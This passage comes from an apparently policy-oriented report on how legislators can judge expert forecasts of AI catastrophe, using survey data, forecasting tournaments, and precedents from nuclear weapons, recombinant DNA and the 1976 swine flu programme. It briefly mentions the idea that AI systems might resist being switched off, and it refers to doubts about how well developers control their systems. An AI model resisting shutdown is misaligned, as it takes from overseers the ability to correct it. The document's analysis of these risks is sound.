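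AI Impacts also asked about policy, and the answers give little support to the claim that scientists want a pause. In 2023, 35% of researchers thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and 38% thought faster progress would be. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when she wrote her defence, so the best figures on extinction predate most of the events that alarmed Congress.

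### Why some researchers are not worried

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether researchers who were unworried about AI risk had not encountered the arguments for it. He invited 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. 21% said they knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

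Field suggests that much scepticism comes from ignorance of the research. If he is right, legislators should check for epistemic trespassing among people who reassure them as well as people who warn them. A scientist who builds excellent image classifiers may never have studied how an AI system could resist being shut down, in which case their confidence on that point would count for little.

But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find an argument far-fetched stop reading about it and those who find it frightening may make a career of it. Knowing more of an argument's terms therefore doesn't show that the argument is right.

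Field's sample makes this second explanation more plausible. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his survey. They strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. If those ten or so people knew the term and few others did, they could have produced most of the correlation.

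Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned people to read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that did not mention extinction, then asked for their views again. The warnings had no clear effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading an argument should have reduced it. But people learn much less from an excerpt than from studying a subject, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

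In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about superhuman AI gave figures similar to or only somewhat higher than those who had not, which fits neither explanation perfectly. Much higher estimates come from groups who chose the subject. At the Harvard talk on extinction, Kestin and Soares recorded a median of about 50% before the talk began, ten times the researchers' median. Attendees at a 2026 summit of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25%. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who expect human-level AI to be far away are less likely to become safety leaders. Few people who think the danger is negligible would take that job, so an advocate who tells a legislator what "safety experts" believe is reporting the views of a group that largely excludes them.

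### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

Surveys of experts don't test whether their beliefs are accurate. To test that, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast many events and tried to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to the journal version of the AI Impacts paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

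By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
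| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The rapid improvement of language models raised all the scores, so these are not really four separate mistakes. Still, a legislator who had relied on the superforecasters would have been much less prepared for 2025 than one who had relied on the experts.

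Some of the experts' success on AI may have come from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress rather than from greater knowledge. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on two climate questions, where they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more.

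Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals neither group did better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasters' answers improved accuracy considerably. A committee seeking a forecast should therefore prefer the median of a panel to one eminent witness, especially since Tetlock found that famous experts were, if anything, slightly less accurate than obscure ones.

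### Mathematics and general intelligence

Forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, three years after the survey. Alpöge guided the early work, so someone could argue over whether AI met the survey's exact description, but the forecast of 2050 would still look far too late.

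Experts with two more years of evidence were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of 339 AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year after the forecast.

The panel was also too cautious about AI's progress in programming. In April 2026, the longest programming tasks that AI could finish with 80% reliability would take a skilled person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* acknowledges that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The superforecasters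 had learned from their earlier mistakes and now expected faster progress than the experts did on several questions.

In a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. O'Donovan and colleagues cite this as evidence that the field is more sober than its most outspoken members. By late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI had published a large collection of other mathematical results.

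These results do not strictly refute the 76%, because developers had improved their training methods as well as enlarging their models, and an AI system can excel at proofs without matching people at everything else. But the systems were developed directly from the ones the respondents doubted, and a minister who had heard "three quarters of experts don't believe in it" and concluded that AI would soon level off would have made a serious mistake. The same goes for the 42% of Field's respondents who thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific, technical and mathematical research, and in mathematics that no longer looks remote.

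In spring 2026, the panel's median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century and, if it did, expected it in 2050. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The panel made this forecast before the autumn's results in mathematics, and its record suggests that the date is more likely to be too late than too early.

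Legislators who cite the panel also need to check what it was asked. According to a correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first misreported the answers to a question about slow and rapid progress. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say each scenario had come true, but the institute presented those shares as the probability of each scenario. An expert who predicts that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario does not necessarily give that scenario a 25% chance.

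### Experts and sceptics who could not persuade each other

Most of the tournament's superforecasters remained far less worried than its AI experts, so the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds, but by the end neither had changed its estimate much.

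The organisers picked people with strong opposing views, so the figures don't represent experts or forecasters in general. But the exercise does show that the disagreement can persist after long discussion between informed people who are trying to understand each other. An afternoon hearing with both Hinton and LeCun is therefore unlikely to resolve it. A more realistic aim would be to get each of them to say on the record what could happen in the next few years that would change his estimate.

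### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such figures. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand how asteroids move. Nobody has comparable past cases or an accepted theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a number on that judgment makes it look more rigorous than it is.

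They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps, because the usual scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates the chance of a rare event. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100. Under the standard method, which squares the error, this hundredfold exaggeration worsens the forecaster's average score by about a hundredth as much as saying 60% when the true chance is 50%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on events that were neither very rare nor unprecedented, so their 0.12% deserves no more automatic trust than the experts' 20%.

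Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument is that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and "experts say 10%" gives them nothing to examine. The obligation is especially strong for expensive measures, such as a ban on superintelligence.

The main reply is that governments cannot avoid guessing. Grace points out that a legislator who decides to leave a technology alone is also betting on how dangerous it is. If legislators ignore the guesses of thousands of researchers, they will be relying on the guess of whoever is in charge. She also thinks the survey disproved a common belief that nobody working on AI takes extinction seriously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also treats subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, but acknowledges that people define "doom" differently and that their figures depend heavily on their assumptions.

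Grace disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it sounds, and mostly about whether a rough number is better than none. She calls the numbers rough estimates that often need more careful analysis, and she does not want anyone to act on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say the risk is zero.

How much the exact risk matters depends on the policy. Requiring AI companies to admit outside evaluators is fairly inexpensive and makes sense whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%, partly because the evaluators could help find out which figure is closer to the truth. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would delay whatever good it might do, and the case for a ban is far stronger at 20%. Some people would support drastic measures even at 0.12%, since 0.12% of eight billion people is almost ten million. But this calculation illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's concern, because the 0.12% is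 a guess. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, the expected number of deaths would fall below ten thousand. A legislator can reasonably use the surveys to decide that the danger deserves investigation, but they are too crude to determine how strict a law should be.

### From capabilities to extinction

Several experts who warned about AI were right about how fast it would improve, and Amodei's date of 2026 for powerful AI held up better than most. That record does not by itself show that their estimates of catastrophe are reliable, because those estimates also depend on whether developers can control AI and on how people and governments respond to it.

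Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of superintelligence this century at 80%. One thinks it would have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and the other thinks 0.1%. Their overall estimates are 8% and 0.08%, a hundredfold difference, yet they would score the same on every question about AI's progress. Hinton's prediction about radiologists went wrong at a similar step, when he inferred what would happen in hospitals from what AI could do with images.

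The tournament data support this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found almost no relationship. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship, but so far the scores don't show whether the more worried or the less worried forecasters are right about extinction.

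Time will not settle these forecasts as it settled the ones about mathematics. If humanity does not survive to 2100, nobody will be able to check them. If it does, the result will only slightly favour the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, over the people who put it at 20%, because the second group also thought survival was 80% likely. By Bayes' rule, survival would count in the sceptics' favour by a factor of only about 1.25.

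Still, fast progress in AI gives some people reason to change their estimates of the danger. Anyone who gave a low figure because they thought powerful AI was many decades away should now raise it or explain what else supports it. Fast progress gives no such reason to someone who already expected powerful AI soon but trusted developers to control it. For that person, the Hugging Face breach is more relevant evidence than the Riemann proof, because it shows how well a leading company controlled the systems it already had.

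## Past cases in which scientists warned about their own technology

Nobody can yet check experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction, but historians can check earlier warnings from two groups of scientists about technologies they were developing. Physicists warned about nuclear weapons between 1939 and 1949, and the weapons became far more powerful than the early warnings suggested. In the 1970s, biologists warned about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, but the experiments turned out to be nearly harmless.

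### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He and Enrico Fermi had found signs that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Few politicians had heard of Szilard, so he and two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt.

Einstein had not worked on chain reactions, and he began the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939) by telling Roosevelt that his view came from unpublished work by Fermi and Szilard. In the text that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduces, he called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable" but "much less certain" than the chain reaction itself. He thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, so he imagined a boat carrying one into a port. Szilard supplied most of the argument, but according to the Bulletin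 of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*, Einstein helped to write and revise the letter and to decide how it should reach the president.

Roosevelt received Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb in October 1939 and set up a committee, which obtained $6,000 for its first experiments. The American project grew quickly only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that about 11 kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb. Einstein's fame won the president's attention, but the calculation by the much less famous British scientists probably did more to get the bomb built.

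Einstein's evidence about Germany was weaker. He had noticed that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that a senior official's son worked at an institute studying uranium. Germany did have a project, but it never came close to producing a weapon. Einstein later said that if he had known it would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger". His warning had encouraged the American government to build the weapon he feared. President Trump similarly treats the power of superintelligence as a reason to reach it before China.

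### The Franck Report

In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme, wrote to the government about what would happen after the war. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group, which included Szilard. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), the group wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" about national and international policy. They spoke anyway because hardly anyone outside the project knew that the danger existed. This is a good defence against the charge of epistemic trespassing, since secrecy had kept nearly all diplomats from studying the question.

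They considered several ways of protecting the United States and rejected them. Secrecy would fail within a few years because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. Buying up uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, almost certainly had some. A larger stock of bombs might tempt a frightened enemy to strike first. The remaining options were an international agreement or, failing that, scattering the people and industry of America's big cities across the country.

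The Franck Report argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make other countries too distrustful to agree to international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. If an agreement looked impossible anyway, the report said, the US government should consider keeping the bomb hidden for longer to extend its lead.

The report was secret, so legislators could not weigh this advice. Four scientific advisers considered a demonstration: Fermi, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. They answered on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems. Both groups said they lacked political expertise, but they gave opposite political advice.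 The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

A demonstration might not have prevented the arms race. Stalin had begun a bomb project during the war, and spies inside the Manhattan Project were already helping it.

### Civilian control

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic research and punished breaches of secrecy severely. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it. Many younger scientists from the wartime laboratories opposed it, formed a federation, and went to Washington to teach members of Congress about atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission.

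The younger scientists knew from experience how secrecy slowed research, because the project's rules had kept them from talking to colleagues. But they had no special knowledge of whether civilians would manage the weapons more wisely than generals. Congress sided with them against the more famous men, but the act gave them less than they had hoped for. It kept strict secrecy, even from Britain, which had helped build the bomb, and the civilian commission went on to expand weapons production enormously.

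### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This weapon would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion explosion. The advisers' report kept its technical assessment separate from its recommendations, so a reader could accept one without the other (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The advisers gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

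All eight members present nevertheless opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally, because it could destroy so large an area that it "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and that America's atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

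The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he regretfully could not conclude that the country should hold back. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprints an exchange from a 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, in which a lawyer pressed Oppenheimer on his earlier claim of "surprising unanimity". Politicians who hear that a panel was unanimous should ask whether any members were absent.

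Teller and Lawrence campaigned for the hydrogen bomb with the help of McMahon, who now chaired Congress's atomic energy committee. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* summarises their argument that the Soviets would build one sooner or later, so holding back would at best make America a second-class power, and that the weapon was morally no different from any other. Most of the atomic energy commissioners sided with Oppenheimer.

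President Truman cited no scientist when he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) described the decision as part of his "responsibility as Commander in Chief". Leading physicists disagreed about the bomb, so their names could not settle the matter, and much of it depended on Soviet behaviour, which a president had as much right to judge as they did. But the public had no chance to hear the advisers' reasons first, although the advisers had asked the government to release enough information for a public statement.

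| Judgment | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein: uranium might make extremely powerful bombs | Technical | The first exploded six years later |
| Einstein: they might be too heavy for aircraft | Technical | Aircraft dropped both bombs on Japan |
| Franck's group: other countries might overcome America's head start in three or four years | Technical and industrial | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in just over four |
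| Franck's group: in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT | Technical | One did so five weeks later, and a 1954 test equalled 15 million tons |
| Franck's group: the first bombs might not break Japan's will | Political and military | Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed |
| Franck's group: Americans might not support using the bomb | Political | 85% approved in a Gallup poll that August |
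| Oppenheimer's committee: a hydrogen bomb was more likely than not within five years | Technical | The United States tested one in three |
| Oppenheimer's committee: smaller hydrogen bombs would not be economical | Technical | America's arsenal now consists of them |
| Oppenheimer's committee majority: the Soviets might not have one within a decade | Technical and political | They tested one in six years |
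| Oppenheimer's committee majority: American restraint might help to limit war | Political | Nobody tried it |

The physicists were most reliable on whether a weapon would work. They were much worse at predicting what later versions would be like, which was also a technical question. Franck's group worked in Chicago, and secrecy kept most of its members from knowing how far the bomb's designers had got. Oppenheimer's committee made the more important mistake, because its moral case depended partly on the belief that a hydrogen bomb was worth building only if it was too big to aim at a military target.

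The hydrogen bomb design that Teller was promoting in 1949 would not have worked, and the committee was right to doubt it. But Teller was right that some version would succeed. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that eventually made much smaller hydrogen bombs practical. Teller's later advice on an X-ray laser proved far worse.

Nobody can test the political advice directly, but Herbert York estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken it. In the case he thought most likely, the Soviets would have tested their first true hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958 instead of 1955, because they would not have learned from an American test that a better design existed. In the worst plausible case, they would still have tested it in 1955, and the Americans, alarmed by an earlier Soviet test in 1953, would have had their own by April 1956 at the latest. In both cases the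 United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs and a tested design with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT, so York concluded that restraint would have been safe.

York's view deserves some weight because he had directed a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs. But even he thought the chance of preventing or greatly delaying such weapons was well below half. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, the committee's advice was safe to follow but would have achieved little.

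### The biologists' warning

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment. Berg's laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One possible next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg asked other colleagues, then postponed that step. Donald Fredrickson later had to regulate such work as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of it.

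By 1974 new techniques had made it easy to combine genes. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and asked the NIH to oversee experiments that would measure the risk.

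Laboratories everywhere complied with the letter's request for a pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the leading technique, so they were asking to delay their own work. That makes the letter a statement against interest, though they gave up fairly little, because the pause lasted only until the following February and nobody fell behind a rival as long as everyone stopped.

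The signatories were leading experts in moving genes, but they knew much less than specialists in infectious disease about whether an altered bacterium could survive outside a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and start an epidemic.

### Asilomar

This gap became obvious in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the experiments could resume. One panel proposed elaborate safety rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real outbreaks, asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. A legislator with no scientific training could have asked the same question. The members admitted, rather sheepishly in Fredrickson's telling, that they had too little.

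On the third evening a law professor explained who might be liable if someone fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. This made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Cohen, who objected to approving wording he had not seen. Both had signed the 1974 letter. Earlier in the week the biochemist Maxine Singer had asked Watson what had changed in six months to make him want the moratorium lifted.

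The NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, which were graded in three levels. The middle level required a strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their NIH grants.

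### The Cambridge hearings

The guidelines did not satisfy everyone who lived near the laboratories. In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings at which scientists argued on both sides. The council paused the work and appointed a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist. After questioning experts for months, the board unanimously recommended in early 1977 that the research proceed under the NIH rules and a few extra precautions, and the council agreed.

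*Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the lasting effect was to make the hazards of gene splicing a matter of urban public health rather than national research policy. Local rules did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

The board is good evidence that laypeople can reach a sensible judgment on a technical dispute without simply deferring to the most eminent witness. But its members had months to consider one question, which is more time than most legislators have.

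### Why Congress passed no law

Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with six seats for people who had never worked in biological research. The main House bill would have left regulation to the health secretary. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee in charge, wrote a memo for a simpler bill in early 1978. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, he recalls that nobody in the debate wanted safety standards other than the NIH's. The dispute was mostly about who would enforce rules that most scientists already accepted.

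By then many of those who had raised the alarm were trying to stop the bills. Sullivan reported in *Legislating the Laboratories* that 277 people at two research conferences in the summer of 1977 had signed protests. Watson complained that "hysterics" had filled biological laboratories with imaginary monsters. A coalition of scientific societies objected that Kennedy's bill would create needless bureaucracy. The coalition also objected that the bill would give too much authority to lay people, Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

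New evidence had changed some minds. The original warning had been made without specialists in infection. In June 1977 about 50 of these specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that laboratory work could not turn K-12, the standard research strain of *E. coli*, into the cause of an epidemic. Researchers there described tests on human volunteers which suggested that K-12 could not establish itself outside the laboratory.

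Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, is the most convincing example of a scientist who changed his mind because of evidence. In 1974 he stopped some of his own experiments and argued for tighter restrictions than Berg's. He then spent years breeding a version of E. coli K-12 that could not survive outside the lab, and by 1977 he thought the danger had gone.

Other scientists feared regulation before the Falmouth meeting. At Asilomar, more than two years earlier, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had warned against recommendations "crystallizing into legislation", and Watson had called for an end to the moratorium. Some scientists also had new financial interests. Boyer, for example, had co-founded Genentech in 1976. The evidence the scientists cited was good but narrower than their conclusion, because it concerned one feeble strain of bacteria, while the bills covered recombinant DNA in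 general.

The scientists' reversal weakened the bills but was not the only reason they failed. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) partly attributes the failure to hostility between two House committee chairmen. Zimmerman blamed the many procedural amendments, and thought the loudest scientific critics had misunderstood administrative law. He had helped write the legislation, so he had some reason to blame its critics.

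The lobbying continued in 1978. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Representative Harley Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist to draw up a new bill. Congressional staff found mistakes in its procedural language, and Staggers accepted a colleague's version instead, but that bill failed too. Asking a university to write the law for its own laboratories invites regulatory capture, just as asking an AI company to write the law for AI would.

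### What became of the danger

No recombinant DNA experiment accidentally produced a new epidemic germ over the following three decades, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979 and again in the early 1980s. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

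The fear about K-12 was therefore a false alarm. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the rules delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks caution was right given what anyone knew in 1974, though he was partly judging his own committee's work. The scientists had asked for the tests that could prove them wrong, and most of them accepted the results.

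Their broader worry, that adding a gene could make a germ more dangerous, was sound. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had added one gene to mousepox, a virus that infects mice, and accidentally created a version that killed even many vaccinated mice.

### What the scientists left out

Berg chose the final guest list for Asilomar, and the organisers confined the meeting almost entirely to laboratory safety. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". A group called Science for the People, whose members included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking for public participation before the research resumed, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

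Twenty-five years after the 1975 Asilomar meeting, one of the few non-scientists who had attended brought many of its leaders back together. He recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they agreed the meeting had succeeded only because it stuck to safety. They may well be right, because 150 people could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human genes in four days. But the narrow agenda suited scientists who wanted to return to work, and it left out deliberate misuse.

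The scientists at Asilomar spent four days discussing accidents rather than deliberate harm. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat they posed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had signed the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, but it was secretly starting a programme to use genetic engineering for weapons.

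### Comparisons with AI

In 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar and named its principles after the place. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes from the original Asilomar meeting that oversight and innovation can go together. They did in that case, but it was an easy one because the danger turned out to be tiny, which allowed the NIH to loosen its rules soon afterward. If the Falmouth specialists had found a real risk of epidemics, safety and progress would have conflicted much more.

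MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had commissioned a more sceptical inquiry into whether the scientists had foreseen a danger and acted in time. MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) introduces the study, by Katja Grace, who later ran the survey of AI researchers. She interviewed Berg and David Baltimore, who know the events better than almost anyone but are not neutral judges of the meeting's success, because they organised it.

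Other writers doubt that the precedent applies. *Scientific slop* (2026) argues that restraint works only if a substitute exists, if competitors have little to gain by defecting, or if regulators can control some bottleneck, and that AI meets none of these conditions. The argument is persuasive for the everyday use of chatbots in research, the paper's subject, but less so for the most advanced models, because training them takes huge data centres full of scarce chips, which regulators might be able to control. The paper also counts nuclear proliferation among the cases without a bottleneck, but bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and Franck's group proposed rationing uranium ore in 1945.

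Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* compares AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and calls self-policing by experts "never enough". Even at Asilomar, the scientists' rules worked partly because the NIH could cut off funding to anyone who ignored them. Leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no government agency has the same power over them.

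The two cases also differ in how the warning could be tested. Researchers could feed weakened bacteria to volunteers and learn within weeks whether the bacteria survived. Oppenheimer's committee told the government that only building and exploding a hydrogen bomb would show whether a given design worked. Warnings about today's AI agents can be tested more like the biologists' warning, because evaluators can run the agents in a closed environment and watch what they do. Warnings about superintelligence are more like the one about the hydrogen bomb, because nobody can observe such a system until somebody has built one.

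## Past cases in which deference misled governments

The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 were open about how little they knew. Other governments and presidents have received less careful advice, or have repeated careful advice carelessly. In 1976 President Gerald Ford acted on a warning about an epidemic that never came. In the 1980s a famous physicist promised officials in later administrations a weapon that nobody managed to build, and other physicists reassured them about the climate.

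### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 flu spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and a recruit who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a pig virus in samples from him and three others. The virus resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to the new virus. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, though only 13 had fallen ill. By March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

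The next health secretary asked two Harvard professors, a scholar of the presidency and a physician, to work out what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) traced how a pandemic that scientists had given a modest probability came to seem more likely as their warning reached the White House over two weeks.

| March 1976 | Who | How likely a pandemic was |
|---|---|---|
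| 10th | The CDC's outside advisers, privately | Mostly between 2% and 20%, and few expected a severe one |
| 13th | David Sencer, head of the CDC, in a memo | A "strong possibility" |
| 15th | A health official, when the health secretary asked | "Unknown" |
| 15th | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | There "will be a major flu epidemic", with a million American deaths |
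| 22nd | Officials briefing Ford | Possible, with the probability "unknown" |
| 24th | Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" |

None of the advisers stated the odds of a pandemic aloud at their meeting, because they regarded such numbers as personal judgment, not science. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading flu specialists, did think a pandemic very likely. He had just argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

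A repeat of the 1918 pandemic required the virus both to spread and to be exceptionally deadly. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers had the same probability in mind for each. If each had a 2% chance, the combined chance was 1 in 2,500, and if each had a 20% chance, it was 1 in 25. Mathews treated a repeat as certain, although the memo in front of him did not describe it that way.

Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that once he heard "unknown" he knew the government would have to act. No politician could tell voters after a disaster that the chance had been only 2% or 5%. Vaccine officials reasoned similarly, and one warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. A politician who is more afraid of blame for doing too little than for doing too much will treat almost any warning as a reason to act, so it matters a great deal who checks the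 warning first.

### Ford's show of hands

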